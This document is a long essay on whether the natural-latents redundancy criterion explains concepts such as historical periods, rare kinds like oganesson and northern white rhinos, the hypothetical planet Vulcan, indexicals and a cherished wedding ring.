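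Danto imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows everything that happens as it happens, including what people are thinking, and instantly writes it down. The Chronicler's account of 1618 would contain every shot and every speech, but it could not contain the sentence "The Thirty Years War began in 1618", because that description depends on events that had not yet happened.

The same is true of "The French Revolution began in 1789", if the Revolution means the whole sequence that led to the republic and Napoleon. Suppose one part is the complete records of 1789 and another is the complete records of 1799. The 1789 records show an uprising but not what it started, and the 1799 records, without their references to earlier years, show a coup but not what it finished. A description that connects the two events needs both parts, so it fails the strong redundancy condition across times.

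Later records don't have this limitation, since any modern textbook can give both dates. Textbooks also agree with each other much more than the records of 1789 and 1799 do. However, their writers learned the standard periods from earlier books, so the agreement partly reflects what happened in eighteenth-century France and partly a habit of dividing history into chapters. Even given what happened in France, the textbooks are not independent of each other, unlike the clay in Denmark and New Zealand.

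A concept built from records is therefore partly about the event and partly about the records. Many of its facts come from the event, but the people who wrote about the event partly set the concept's limits.

### One boundary, several or none?

Most ways of comparing sightings of the Moon give the same grouping, which is the stability that Wentworth and Lorell look for. The Revolution gets a different end date depending on whether we group the years by who governed, by whether France was at war, or by whether the form of government was in dispute.

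Mathiez, Lefebvre and Furet all include the storming of the Bastille, the end of feudal privileges, the execution of the king in 1793 and the Terror that followed. Someone who says "the French Revolution" without further explanation can count on listeners to include these events. The criterion therefore supports a shared core from 1789 to 1794, with several reasonable boundaries beyond it.

Wentworth similarly concluded that the right boundary for the ship of Theseus depends on what someone wants to predict. Someone explaining why France had so many constitutions in the nineteenth century may need to extend the Revolution to 1880, but that extension may add little to an explanation of the Terror. Redundancy can show that each period is coherent for its purpose, but not which purpose to use.

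Even when the criterion leaves several candidate boundaries, it is useful because it rules out groupings such as a "revolution" consisting only of the Tuesdays between 1789 and 1799. Those Tuesdays would have no more in common with one another than with the Wednesdays.

### A conversation nobody remembers

Suppose two strangers shared a coach to Lyon in the spring of 1789 and talked for an hour. Neither wrote anything down or told anyone about it. Both forgot the conversation within a few years, and they have been dead for two centuries.

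The conversation was as real as the impact. It happened at a definite time and place, and it had a clearer beginning and end than the Revolution. For a while it had some redundancy, since each traveller could have reported what the other had said. Now no letter, diary or memory remains from which to recover any of it. Cleland accepts that an event may leave no traces in the present, and adds that the information in traces degrades with time.

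The conversation may still slightly affect the motion of molecules somewhere. But the redundancy criterion requires information that observers can recover, and no separate part of the world would let an observer work out what the travellers said.

Historians do know that strangers talked in coaches, because many people described such journeys. That knowledge supports a kind concept and lets someone refer to "whatever those two discussed". But historians would have the same knowledge if these two travellers had sat in silence, and nothing they can now observe distinguishes the two cases.

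Redundancy can therefore fall to almost nothing while the facts about an event stay the same. It can also rise again. If someone found one traveller's lost diary, historians could form a concept of that conversation, although they would have no second account to check it against.

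## Atoms of oganesson, the last northern white rhinos and life on Earth: kinds with few known members

Oganesson, the element with atomic number 118, is a kind that any number of atoms could belong to, but physicists have reported making only five or six. There is therefore hardly any of the repetition of information across members that is supposed to make kinds the easy case for the redundancy criterion. Chemists nevertheless have a clear concept of oganesson. Whether a few members are enough depends largely on how much they differ.

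### Three flips and a thousand flips

Wentworth and Lorell introduce the problem with a coin whose bias, its long-run share of heads, is unknown. The parts are the individual flips. Given the bias, the flips are independent, so the bias satisfies mediation. With three flips it fails redundancy, because nobody can work out the bias from one or two flips.

No other latent does better. A flip has only two possible results, so a latent that an observer could read off any single flip has at most two values. If it has two, it must correspond to the result of each of the three flips, but flips of the same coin often differ. If it has only one, it contains no information and can't explain why the flips are related. They are related because each flip is evidence about the bias. For someone who initially treats every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the second flip matches the first with probability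 2/3.

Wentworth and Lorell split 1,000 coin flips into two halves and treat each half as one part. The halves are independent given the coin's bias, and an observer can estimate the bias well from either half, so the bias is a natural latent across the two.

The improvement is easy to calculate. For the same observer, the standard deviation of the bias is about 0.29 before any flips. One flip narrows it only to about 0.24, while 500 flips narrow it to about 0.02. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, these numbers follow the formula for n carriers. The initial variance T is 1/12, and flips of a given coin have an average variance S of 1/6. After n flips, the share of the initial variance that remains is on average

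1 / (1 + n/2)

This is 67 percent after one flip and 0.4 percent after 500.

A reader asked how three flips could be fundamentally different from 1,000, since the mathematics is the same. The reply was that they differ only in degree. Three flips also have a natural latent, but only if one accepts very large errors.

### Thousands of dogs, one mai tai

Wentworth and Lorell treat dogs like coin flips, because any single dog might have only three legs. As parts, they use separate random sets of 1,000 or 10,000 dogs, without sorting by breed. Each set is large enough to show how many legs dogs usually have. Random choice also helps with mediation, because littermates resemble each other in ways that general facts about dogs don't explain, but most dogs in a large random set are not close relatives.

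By contrast, they remarked that studying one or a few mai tais closely could be enough. The two conditions for a natural latent are the same for drinks and dogs, so the difference must come from the drinks and dogs themselves.

Each member of a kind is a carrier. After someone has seen n members, the share of their uncertainty about the kind's average that remains is 1/(1 + nT/S). T is the variation between kinds, which is roughly how uncertain someone is before meeting an unfamiliar kind, and S is the variation within the kind. The table shows the uncertainty that remains after seeing 1, 3 or 20 members.

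| Variation within the kind | 1 member | 3 members | 20 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hundredth of the variation between kinds | 0.99% | 0.33% | 0.05% |
| Equal to the variation between kinds | 50% | 25% | 4.8% |
| Ten times the variation between kinds | 91% | 77% | 33% |

Bartenders make mai tais from a recipe, so mai tais differ from each other much less than they differ from beer or milk. The top row applies to the chemical composition of mai tais, and one drink is enough.

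Dogs belong in different rows for different properties. One dog is enough to learn that dogs have a single heart, but it is a poor guide to their weight, since a Great Dane can weigh more than twenty times as much as a chihuahua. One dog is usually enough for the number of legs, because nearly every dog has four, and Wentworth and Lorell's large sets guard against the occasional exception. So it makes little sense to ask how many dogs a learner needs for the concept "dog", just as it made little sense to ask how many documents a language model needs to learn a person.

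The remark about mai tais also sets a low standard, because it requires the composition only to within the usual variation among mai tais. A typical mai tai meets that standard by definition, just as a typical dog's weight is within the usual range for dogs. But dogs' weights vary so much that this range would hardly distinguish dogs from goats.

The table assumes that members vary along a bell curve. Another reader pointed out that this fails for things such as earthquakes, pandemics and wealth, where a few cases are far larger than the rest. One billionaire can multiply the average wealth of a thousand people, so two random samples of a thousand can have very different averages. Such samples do share the rate at which cases become rarer as they get larger.

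Even when the members of a kind hardly vary, someone who has seen only one can't tell which of its features the others have. For example, a person who has seen a single mai tai doesn't know whether the paper umbrella is part of the recipe. A reader compared a natural latent to the words that appear in all of 100 books, and objected that nobody could know which words these are without reading every book. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about natural abstractions, replied that any one book contains all the shared words, although a reader can't tell from that book alone which ones they are. If the books have a natural latent, a second book is enough to find out, because the words that any two books share are then the same words that all 100 share.

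### Five or six atoms

Physicists at Dubna, near Moscow, first made oganesson in 2002 by firing calcium nuclei at a californium target. All the atoms they have reported belong to one isotope, oganesson-294, which has 118 protons and 176 neutrons. Atoms of the same isotope in their lowest energy state are exactly alike, so they do not differ in properties such as mass. One atom would therefore be enough to determine such a property for the whole isotope, and the only errors would come from the measurement.

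The half-life is a different matter. Each atom decays at a random moment, and the lifetimes of atoms that decay in this way have a standard deviation as large as their average. Five atoms therefore give the average lifetime only to within about

1/√5 ≈ 45%

Physicists put the half-life of oganesson at about 0.7 milliseconds, with wide margins of error. Although its atoms are identical, measuring the half-life precisely would take many of them, just as measuring a coin's bias takes many flips.

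Nobody has observed oganesson's chemistry, because the atoms don't last long enough. Chemists predict it with quantum theory, which they have tested on many other elements. Their calculations suggest that oganesson would be a solid at room temperature, because the electrons near such a heavy nucleus move fast enough for relativity to alter how the outer ones behave. A simpler method, extrapolating from other elements in the same column of the periodic table, would predict a gas, like neon, argon and radon.

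Most of the concept of oganesson thus comes from other kinds of atom. The five or six known oganesson atoms show that the element can exist and roughly how long its atoms last. The rest depends on laws that have held for every element physicists have been able to test.

### A mother and her daughter

Most zoologists class the northern white rhino as a subspecies of the white rhino. The last male, Sudan, died in 2018. As of 2025, the only survivors were two females in Kenya, Najin and her daughter Fatu.

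Najin and Fatu provide less information about their subspecies than two unrelated animals would, because they are mother and daughter and share half their genes. Suppose a trait depends entirely on genes and varies as much within the subspecies as between kinds. Observing two unrelated animals would leave 33 percent of the initial uncertainty about the subspecies' average. Observing Najin and Fatu leaves 43 percent, about as much as observing 1.3 unrelated animals would, and observing only one of them would leave 50 percent. Losing one would therefore take away little information about what northern white rhinos are like, though it would be a disaster for the subspecies.

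The last two northern white rhinos were both born in a Czech zoo and moved to Kenya in 2009, so whatever they have in common may come from captivity rather than from being northern white rhinos. This is a shared error, like that of observers who all see the Moon from the same side.

Information about northern white rhinos also exists outside the living animals. Museums hold skeletons and skins, and a laboratory in San Diego keeps frozen cells from about a dozen northern white rhinos. Field biologists took notes on the last wild population, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Thousands of southern white rhinos are alive, and they probably resemble their northern relatives in most aspects of anatomy and digestion.

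These sources preserve different information. A geneticist can read a genome from frozen cells but can't learn from them how a mother defended her calf from lions. A skeleton shows an animal's size, but only field notes and films show how wild herds behaved. The number of useful carriers therefore depends on the property, and it may already be zero for some aspects of wild behaviour.

### One known origin of life

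The Earth contains an enormous number of organisms, but as far as biologists know, they all descend from one common ancestor. They store hereditary information in nucleic acids such as DNA and build proteins mostly from the same 20 amino acids. With small variations, they also use the same genetic code, which matches triplets of DNA letters to amino acids.

The genetic code is extremely redundant, since a biologist can work it out from almost any cell, but it may reveal little about life in general. If the code arose by accident in the common ancestor, every organism inherited it, and studying more organisms will never show that it was accidental.

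The formula still applies if the carriers are origins of life instead of organisms. Suppose separate origins differ from one another by as much as a biologist's initial uncertainty about life in general. Studying every organism from one origin would leave at least 50 percent of that uncertainty, and also studying those from a second, independent origin would lower this minimum to 33 percent. A single microbe from elsewhere could therefore be more informative about life in general than the next million species from Earth, provided its origin was independent. A Martian microbe might share an origin with life on Earth, because rocks have travelled between the two planets.

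The assumption that origins of life differ that much is a guess. One origin is nearly enough to show what life in general is like if chemistry pushes all life towards much the same design, but it is a very poor sample if the design is mostly accident. Biologists can't measure how much origins vary without at least two to compare.

The concept of life on Earth has a natural latent across countless organisms and is as well supported as any concept in biology, but the broader concept of life, which might include beings on other planets, has only one known independent example.

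### Floridium, shreebles and the Barratos

In 1843 the philosopher John Stuart Mill asked why a single instance is sometimes enough for a general conclusion, while in other cases huge numbers of agreeing instances prove very little. Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983), in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, answered that it depends largely on how much people expect a kind to vary in the property concerned. They tested whether people with little statistical training reason this way.

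In one study, 46 psychology students imagined exploring a little-known island. They read about a rare element called floridium, a bird called the shreeble and a people called the Barratos. Some read about one example of each, while others read about 3 or 20, all with the same properties. The students then estimated what percentage of all floridium, shreebles or male Barratos on the island had each property, and gave their reasons.

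For both floridium and the Barratos' skin colour, the most common estimate was 100 percent even after a single sample. Students were more cautious after 20 blue shreebles or 20 obese Barratos than after one piece of floridium. The table shows two of their reasons and leaves out students who gave neither.

| Property | Students who expected members to be alike | Their estimate | Students who expected members to vary | Their estimate |
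|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floridium conducts electricity | 31 | 98% | 8 | 82% |
| Floridium burns with a green flame | 31 | 97% | 6 | 82% |
| Barratos have brown skin | 31 | 98% | 8 | 80% |
| Shreebles nest in eucalyptus trees | 8 | 96% | 19 | 78% |
| Shreebles are blue | 6 | 95% | 22 | 75% |
| Barratos are obese | 5 | 79% | 31 | 53% |

This is roughly how someone using the formula for n carriers would respond. One member is enough when all are alike, but the number matters when they vary. Estimates of obesity rose clearly with sample size. The evidence for the birds is weaker, because the effect of sample size on estimates of their colour was not statistically reliable.

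The students had no data on how much shreebles vary, so they relied on what they believed about birds. Such beliefs can be systematically wrong. In a 1980 experiment by George Quattrone and Edward Jones, students from Princeton and Rutgers watched a student make a choice, such as whether to listen to rock or classical music. They drew stronger conclusions about the whole student body when they thought the person came from the other university. People have seen less of the variety in other groups than in their own.

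Nisbett and colleagues repeated this with 115 students at the University of Michigan and found a difference of similar size, though it was marginally significant. They also asked half the students to begin by listing a university's most common subjects, ethnic backgrounds and religions. Thinking about what was typical made these students generalise more, even though they learned nothing new.

Kinds with few known members carry the same risk. Someone who has met two northern white rhinos has had little chance to see how they differ from one another, and may mistake this lack of evidence for evidence that all northern white rhinos are alike.

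### Learning variation from other kinds

People's beliefs about variation can also come from experience. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, built a mathematical model of how this works. They started from an example by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which someone empties several bags of marbles and finds that some contain only black marbles and others only white ones. If the first marble from a new bag is black, the person will expect the whole bag to be black. Goodman called the belief that each bag has a uniform colour an overhypothesis.

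The model estimates the mix of colours in each bag. At the same time, on a higher level, it estimates how uniform bags tend to be and how common each colour is overall. These higher-level estimates in effect supply S and T.

Kemp and colleagues applied the model to a version of the Barratos question. They gave it data on 20 members of each of 20 other tribes. Every tribe had a uniform skin colour, but obesity rates ranged from 10 to 40 percent. After one brown and obese member of a new tribe, the model predicted that about 99 percent of the tribe would be brown. It needed many more members before it predicted that most were obese. Another version, which couldn't learn at the higher level, predicted that only 75 percent would be brown and the same share obese, because data on other tribes couldn't affect its predictions about a new one.

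How the examples are spread across kinds matters a great deal. With 64 marbles from uniform bags, the model's confidence that bags are uniform was highest when the marbles came from 32 bags, two from each. Its confidence was lower with 32 marbles from each of two bags. One marble from each of 64 bags provided no information about variation within bags.

Replacing the marbles with measurements shows why. Single members of many different kinds vary by T + S, and a learner who knows only the sum can't separate the two. Two members of the same kind differ only because of S, so the learner can estimate S from pairs and subtract it from the sum to get T. Ruthenis made a similar point about the second book. An observer needs at least two members of something to learn which properties its members share, but they don't have to be two members of the rare kind itself.

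Toddlers seem able to learn in this way. In a study by Linda Smith and colleagues, 17-month-olds played for eight weeks with two examples from each of four invented categories. The two examples always had the same shape but differed in size, colour and texture. When the children were then shown a new object from a fifth category and given three others to choose from, they picked the one with the same shape 70 percent of the time. Children of that age don't normally favour shape in such tests. The vocabulary of the children in the study also grew outside the laboratory, which fits the model if knowing about shape helps a child learn nouns from very few examples.

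The model doesn't fit all the results. Children who received the same training without hearing names for the categories didn't extend the preference for shape to new categories. Kemp and colleagues predicted that they would if they understood which objects belonged together. The children may not have understood this, or names may have a special role that the model leaves out.

A learner must also know which other kinds are relevant. Shape is a good guide to cups but not to milk, which takes the shape of its container. An extended version of the model sorted four categories into objects and substances by itself, from two examples of each category. The same problem arises for the rare kinds here. Chemists can learn how uniform elements are from over a hundred others, and zoologists can study other subspecies of large mammals, but biologists have no other origins of life, and nobody knows which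 other kinds would be a good substitute.

### What children actually see

The tribes in the model all had 20 known members, but in real experience the numbers are much less even. In *Characterizing the visual representation of objects from the child's view*, Yang, Sepuri and colleagues (2026) analysed 868 hours of video from BabyView, a collection of recordings from cameras that young children wear at home. The 31 children were 5 to 36 months old. A program searched more than 3 million frames for common objects. A few categories, such as cups and chairs, dominated what the children saw, and most appeared rarely.

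*Quantifying infants' everyday experiences with objects in a large corpus* (Yang, Sepuri and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the same recordings, gives penguins and vitamins as examples of rare sights. Children tended to learn the words for common sights sooner, but this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for how often people say each word and how concrete it is. On a test sample, about 71 percent of the objects the program reported were really there, so the counts for rare categories are rough.

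Many categories, especially animals, appeared mostly as pictures or toys. A small child may therefore learn what a penguin is without seeing a real one. Pictures of penguins are records, but those by illustrators who copy the same conventions aren't independent.

A child may encounter few members of even a common kind. Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025), in *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, studied recordings of 87 mealtimes from 14 infants aged 7 to 11 months. They counted individual objects in eight categories, such as cups, spoons and tables. On average, one object accounted for 48 percent of an infant's encounters with a category, and the top three for 78 percent. They also cite an older diary study in which one boy's experience of "ducks" consisted mainly of a toy mallard, a soap dish and a Donald Duck sweet dispenser.

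An infant who looks at one cup a thousand times learns that cup well but little about how cups differ. If one cup accounts for 48 percent of all encounters, the average over all encounters can be no more accurate than the average of 1/0.48² ≈ 4.3 different cups. Infants nevertheless recognise cups they have never seen.

Ramirez and colleagues tested whether such lopsided experience could be an advantage. They trained image-recognition programs on small sets of pictures in which either a few individuals dominated each category or all individuals were equally common. The programs trained mostly on a few individuals were slightly better at classifying new ones, whereas the formula for n carriers would predict the opposite. One possible explanation is that a learner who has seen one cup from every angle knows something about how any cup's appearance can change. Repeated encounters with one member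 would then help the learner recognize others of its kind, though nobody has tested this directly on infants.

More recent work with BabyView suggests that learning words from images depends heavily on earlier visual learning. Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, trained models to link words with images in 2,441 hours of video from 48 children. They then tested whether each model could choose which of four pictures matched a word. The best model scored 81.6 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Its visual system had already learned from about 1.7 billion internet images. Models whose visual systems had learned only from the children's videos did far worse, although they received the same words.

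The test used words for 60 common objects, so the result isn't specifically about rare kinds. It does show that a learner can make much better use of the same examples if it already has a good way of representing objects in general, which in this case came from a vast number of images of other things.

### Firs, acacias and trees

Ruthenis has suggested how natural latents could capture this dependence on other kinds. His example starts with the problem that no single latent works for all trees, because two firs have more in common than a fir and an acacia do.

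Suppose each tree carries 100 bits of information common to all trees, 50 bits common to its type and 30 bits of its own. The 100 bits alone are readable from any tree, but they fail mediation because they don't explain why two firs share another 50 bits. Adding the 50 bits about firs fixes this for firs but fails redundancy, because those bits aren't readable from an acacia.

Ruthenis's solution is to find the latents in two stages. The first stage yields three latents of 150 bits each, one for firs, one for acacias and one for elms. Ruthenis then treats these latents as the parts and looks for a latent across them. In the example, any two types share exactly the 100 bits common to all trees, so those bits are a natural latent across types. Ruthenis calls "tree" a second-order latent. Many more stages could follow, leading from trees to plants and from plants to living things.

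Suppose a botanist finds a single tree of an unknown type. She already knows the 100 bits about trees in general from firs and acacias. The specimen has 80 more, 50 shared by its type and 30 specific to that tree. She can't tell which are which by examining it alone, but she may have learned from other types that leaf shape usually belongs to the type and a crooked trunk usually doesn't.

The proposal thus explains part of a rare kind by using common ones. Repetition across firs and acacias can supply the 100 bits that are the same for every type of tree. But the other 50 bits, which distinguish the new type, have to come from its own members. Likewise, southern white rhinos provide a lot of information about white rhinos in general, but none about what is peculiar to northern ones.

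The second stage needs enough types, just as the first needs enough trees. The ginkgo is the only living species in its division of plants, so botanists must turn to fossils to compare it with close relatives. Life on Earth is the only known example of life, so there are no others to compare it with to find a latent for life in general.

The result also depends on how the observer groups things at the first stage. In a separate discussion, a reader considered sorting trees by whose backyard they grow in. The backyard latents might capture how well each owner waters the trees, but nobody could later recover the trees' biological families from them. Someone who meets a rare kind has to place it in the right hierarchy before knowledge of other kinds can help.

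### A species as one large individual

All of this treats the northern white rhino as a kind with few members. The biologist Michael Ghiselin argued in *A Radical Solution to the Species Problem* (1974) that a species is instead an individual with organisms as its parts, and the philosopher David Hull developed this view in *A Matter of Individuality* (1978). On this view, Fatu is part of her species as one of her cells is part of her.

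Their main reason is that species have histories. Unlike gold, a species begins at some time and place, changes, may split in two and eventually dies out. An organism needs the right ancestry to belong to its species, but it doesn't need any particular feature, so an albino tiger with three legs is still a tiger.

Hull concluded from this that if animals exactly like an extinct species of pterodactyl evolved again from different ancestors, they would be a new species. By contrast, an atom with 118 protons is oganesson wherever and whenever it formed.

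Critics reply that the parts of a species are much less closely connected than the parts of an ordinary individual. A rhino's organs depend on one another, while two populations of a species may have no contact for thousands of years. Many microbes reproduce without mating, so little except ancestry connects one lineage with another. Some philosophers therefore regard species as a special, historical sort of kind.

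Najin and Fatu provide the same information whether they are two members of a kind or two parts of an individual, because the conditions for a natural latent don't distinguish members from parts. But if the northern white rhino is an individual, only its descendants would count as more of it. Calves raised from the frozen cells would therefore count, but identical animals that had evolved on another planet would not, even if they were useful to a zoologist who wanted a larger sample.

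It also changes which concepts count as singular. Life on Earth would be an individual too, a single branching lineage about four billion years old. If ancestry is what makes an animal a dog, then all dogs together would also be one individual. "Dog" would then be a singular concept, like "the Moon", and the thousands of dogs in Wentworth and Lorell's sets would be parts of one scattered object.

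## The planet Vulcan, a wedding ring and the first person on Mars: concepts that repetition does not explain

Zoologists can examine two northern white rhinos, but some concepts offer an observer much less evidence. Nineteenth-century astronomers had detailed concepts of Neptune and Vulcan when nobody had knowingly seen either planet, and only Neptune existed. People already have a concept of the first person on Mars, who may not have been born yet. The owner of a wedding ring can examine it as often as she likes, but nothing she finds will explain why she would refuse an exact copy.

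### Two planets that astronomers calculated

After William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, astronomers used Newton's law of gravity to predict its path, allowing for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn. By the mid-1840s the planet was about two arcminutes from its predicted position, roughly a fifteenth of the Moon's apparent width. Urbain Le Verrier in Paris and John Couch Adams in Cambridge independently worked out that an unknown planet further out could be pulling Uranus off course. On 23 September 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin searched where Le Verrier had suggested and found Neptune less than a degree from that position.

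If the parts are observations of Uranus from different decades, Neptune is the latent that explains why they deviated from predictions in a pattern. Le Verrier calculated from such observations that the planet took 217 years to orbit the Sun and had about 36 times the Earth's mass, but it actually takes 165 years and has 17 times the Earth's mass. A heavier planet further away would have pulled Uranus in much the same way, so the observations determined Neptune's direction much better than its mass or distance.

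Le Verrier tried the same method on Mercury. Its orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, so the point where Mercury is closest to the Sun moves. In modern figures, this point advances by about 575 arcseconds per century relative to the stars (an arcsecond is a 3,600th of a degree). The pull of the other planets accounts for about 532, leaving about 43. In 1859 Le Verrier put the unexplained part at 38, using observations of Mercury crossing the Sun between 1697 and 1848. Simon Newcomb corrected this to 43 in 1882.

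Le Verrier considered whether Venus might be heavier than astronomers thought, but a Venus heavy enough to explain Mercury's motion would also have disturbed the Earth's orbit. He proposed instead that a small planet, or a group of them, orbited closer to the Sun than Mercury. Later that year a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, reported that he had seen a black dot cross the Sun in March. Le Verrier questioned him, believed him and worked out an orbit of just under 20 days. The planet was soon named Vulcan, although Le Verrier estimated its mass at a seventeenth of Mercury's, far too little to explain the anomaly.

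During an eclipse in 1878, two experienced American observers reported unknown objects near the Sun, but the positions they gave did not match. Photographs of later eclipses showed no planet. In 1915 Albert Einstein explained the motion without one. In his theory of gravity, general relativity, an orbit turns by an extra

6πGM / (c² × a × (1 − e²))

radians each time round. GM/c² is about 1.48 kilometres for the Sun, a is Mercury's average distance of 57.9 million kilometres, and e, which measures how elongated the orbit is, is 0.206. The result is about a tenth of an arcsecond per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, which gives 43 arcseconds.

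The evidence for Vulcan was redundant in the same way as the evidence for Neptune. Astronomers could have discarded any one of Mercury's crossings of the Sun and still found the unexplained motion. But the crossings had the motion in common, not a planet. The extra 43 arcseconds per century is a good approximate natural latent across long runs of observations, and astronomers still accept it. Vulcan was only one explanation of it, and the argument for Vulcan assumed that Newton's law was exact. All the calculations shared this mistaken assumption, so repeating them could not reveal the error.

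A steady extra advance of 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's perihelion was equally likely whether Einstein was right or a suitable planet existed, so measuring it a hundred more times would not have changed the odds between the two explanations. Photographs of the sky near the Sun could change them. If a planet would have shown up in nine eclipse photographs out of ten, three photographs without one would have cut the odds that it existed by a factor of 1,000, provided each had an independent chance of missing it. Astronomers ran a test of this kind for Neptune and found it on the first night.

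Many people shared the concept of Vulcan, and a historian can still work out what astronomers believed about it from any one of many books and articles. The facts about Anya Briar Forger also formed a natural latent across her biographies, even though researchers had invented her. Redundancy across records is good evidence that their writers had a common source, but that source need not be the thing they describe.

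### Someone nobody has met

No records yet identify anyone as the first person on Mars. If that person is already alive, nobody can tell which photographs and documents are about them. The concept still has content. Whoever it is will weigh about 38 percent as much on Mars as on Earth and, unless spacecraft become much faster, will have spent months getting there. But all of this follows from what people know about Mars, spaceflight and human beings in general. Ruth Millikan's example of red squares is limited in the same way, because what people know about red squares follows from what they know about red things and squares.

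People can form a huge number of such concepts. A speaker who knows 5,000 nouns and 500 places can form 2.5 million phrases such as "the first piano in Antarctica", and will understand nearly all of them without having heard them before. No learner could find a separate latent for each. The redundancy criterion may explain the component concepts, such as "person" and "Mars", but explaining the phrases also requires a theory of how people combine them.

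The description "the first person on Mars" may fail to pick anyone out, because perhaps nobody will ever go there, or two astronauts will step onto the surface together. The philosopher David Kaplan doubted that a description is enough to name someone even when it fits. In *Quantifying In* (1968), he rejected any theory of names that would let him christen the first child of the twenty-first century "Newman 1" simply by declaring it decades in advance.

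That child has now presumably been born. About four babies were born worldwide every second at the time, and hospitals don't record births that precisely, so probably no record could show which one it was. The description fits someone, but nobody can use it to learn anything about that person.

The concept of the first person on Mars is now only a description, but someone will probably fit it one day. After the landing there would be millions of pictures, and people would have an ordinary singular concept of the astronaut. The description would then be a fact about her, and people could say that she might not have been the first if a crewmate had gone down the ladder before her.

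### Perry's trail of sugar

The philosopher John Perry argues that some singular concepts can't be replaced by any description. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), he describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell them they were making a mess. The trail grew thicker with each circuit. Eventually he realised he was the shopper and stopped to deal with the sack in his own trolley.

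Perry already believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. The belief "I am making a mess" changed his behaviour. If "I" is replaced with a description, the belief no longer explains the change, because he might not realise that the description fits him. Using his name wouldn't explain it either if he had forgotten who he was.

"Now" works the same way. A professor who wants to be punctual believes all morning that the department meeting starts at noon, but stays in his office. At noon he gets up because he comes to believe that it starts now. Words such as "I" and "now", whose reference depends on who uses them and when, are called indexicals.

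The trail of sugar was highly redundant, since any stretch of it showed that someone had a leaking sack. From a complete survey of the shop, Perry could have learned which shopper had the sack, but not which shopper he was. If there were 64 people in the shop, picking himself out would take log2(64) = 6 bits. A latent shared by all the shoppers cannot supply those bits, because it has the same value for everyone, while the answer to "Which one am I?" is different for each shopper.

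Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), argue that Perry's examples show nothing special about "I". Someone can also believe that Clark Kent is in the room without believing that Superman is, and will act differently on learning that they are the same man. This is a fair objection to treating the first person as unique, but it doesn't help the redundancy criterion much, because both cases involve two ways of thinking about one individual that lead to different actions.

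If Peter Strawson was right that descriptions ultimately lead back to what a speaker perceives, then the concept of the first person on Mars also depends on indexicals. Mars is a planet of *this* star, and "first" means first in *this* history.

### A ring and a copying machine

The wedding ring is a different problem, because its owner has no trouble perceiving it or following it through time. Suppose a machine makes a perfect copy, down to the scratches and the engraving. She can predict equally well how either ring will look, feel and fit, but most people would still want the original.

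Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom (2008), in *Children Prefer Certain Individuals over Perfect Duplicates*, tested whether children aged three to six have this preference. They showed the children a "copying machine" made of two boxes with lights and switches. An experimenter put a toy in one box and started the machine, and a moment later an identical toy appeared in the other. It was a conjuring trick, but the children generally believed that the machine had copied the toy.

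Some of the children had an attachment object, such as a blanket or soft toy that they slept with every night. Several refused to let the experimenters copy it, and most of those who agreed wanted the original back. Children who had brought an ordinary favourite toy were much more willing to take the copy.

In a second study, the children put a value on an original and its copy. They often valued the original more if they had heard that it once belonged to Queen Elizabeth II, but not if it was valuable because it was made of silver. Their preference for the Queen's object therefore seems to have depended on its history, since a general distrust of copies could not alone explain the difference.

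Whether the redundancy criterion applies to the ring depends on the choice of parts. *Natural Latents* proves that two variables have an exact natural latent if and only if they are independent given some constraint that ties them together. Suppose the variables are the histories of two rings, exactly one of which was at the wedding. Either history is then enough to tell which ring is the original, and the original's identity is a one-bit natural latent across the two histories. If the parts are instead what the owner can see and feel, they don't contain that bit.

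Even if a camera had recorded where each ring went, the criterion would explain how the owner could know which was hers, but not why she cares. Someone else could see the same footage and regard the rings as interchangeable, as most people do with two new coins.

### What matters to a mouse

The criterion could also include importance. In an online discussion of natural latents, a commenter argued that what cats around the world have in common isn't what matters most about cats. A mouse mainly needs to avoid them, and it must do so every time, including the first, because it may not live long enough to learn from several examples.

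Measuring information in bits also ignores how much is at stake. If one in a thousand rustles that a mouse hears comes from a cat, the answer to "Is this a cat?" contains only about 0.011 bits on average, because it is nearly always no. The mouse would gain far more bits by learning to predict the weather, even though failing to detect the cat could kill it.

Wentworth replied that different latents are natural over different regions of the world. The general features of cats are spread over all the world's cats, whereas one cat's genome is spread over the cells of that cat. An agent with no other information should expect the more widespread latent to be more relevant to it, but can revise this expectation if it has reason to think it will often be near a particular cat.

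This is a sensible way to decide which concepts an agent should learn first. It explains why people have concepts of their own mothers but not of most other people's, and why the mouse should learn about the cat in its house. It works less well for the first person on Mars, who will occupy a tiny region far from almost everyone but interest billions of people. It also doesn't distinguish the wedding ring from its copy, since the owner could keep both in the same drawer.

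The reply also treats importance as a matter of where an agent is likely to be, but the commenter's point was partly about consequences. A single encounter with a cat matters more to a mouse than a thousand with dust, and neither the number of encounters nor the size of the region reflects this difference.

### Chairs and a six-by-six board

Another proposal is that concepts capture whatever helps an agent act. A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's work pointed out that pushing on one part of a gear turns all of it. The gear's parts move together, which makes its rotation speed redundant and also makes the gear useful, but the reader thought that usefulness was closer to what makes an abstraction worth having. For example, many different sounds count as the word "stop", but the word is useful because other people react to it.

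"Chair" is a good test of this idea. Stools, rocking chairs, office chairs and aeroplane seats have very different shapes and materials, but they are united by their use as a seat for one person. Another reader worried that this unites them in a different way from dogs or a volume of gas. The redundancy criterion can still apply, since almost any chair shows that people can sit on it, but only to an observer who has reason to ask about sitting, so a creature without legs might never group these objects together.

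*Abstractions are not Natural* uses a game to argue that goals determine which abstractions an agent forms. The board is a six-by-six grid of squares, each black or white at random. An agent can move a cursor and change the colour of one square at a time. Agent A gets a point for each black square in the top half and each white square in the bottom half. Agent B gets a point for each white square around the edge and each black square in the middle.

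If both must use short programs, A will probably divide the board into top and bottom, and B into edge and middle. They have the same view of the board and differ only in their goals. This is a thought experiment, but it is hard to see how a short program could play either game without a division like this.

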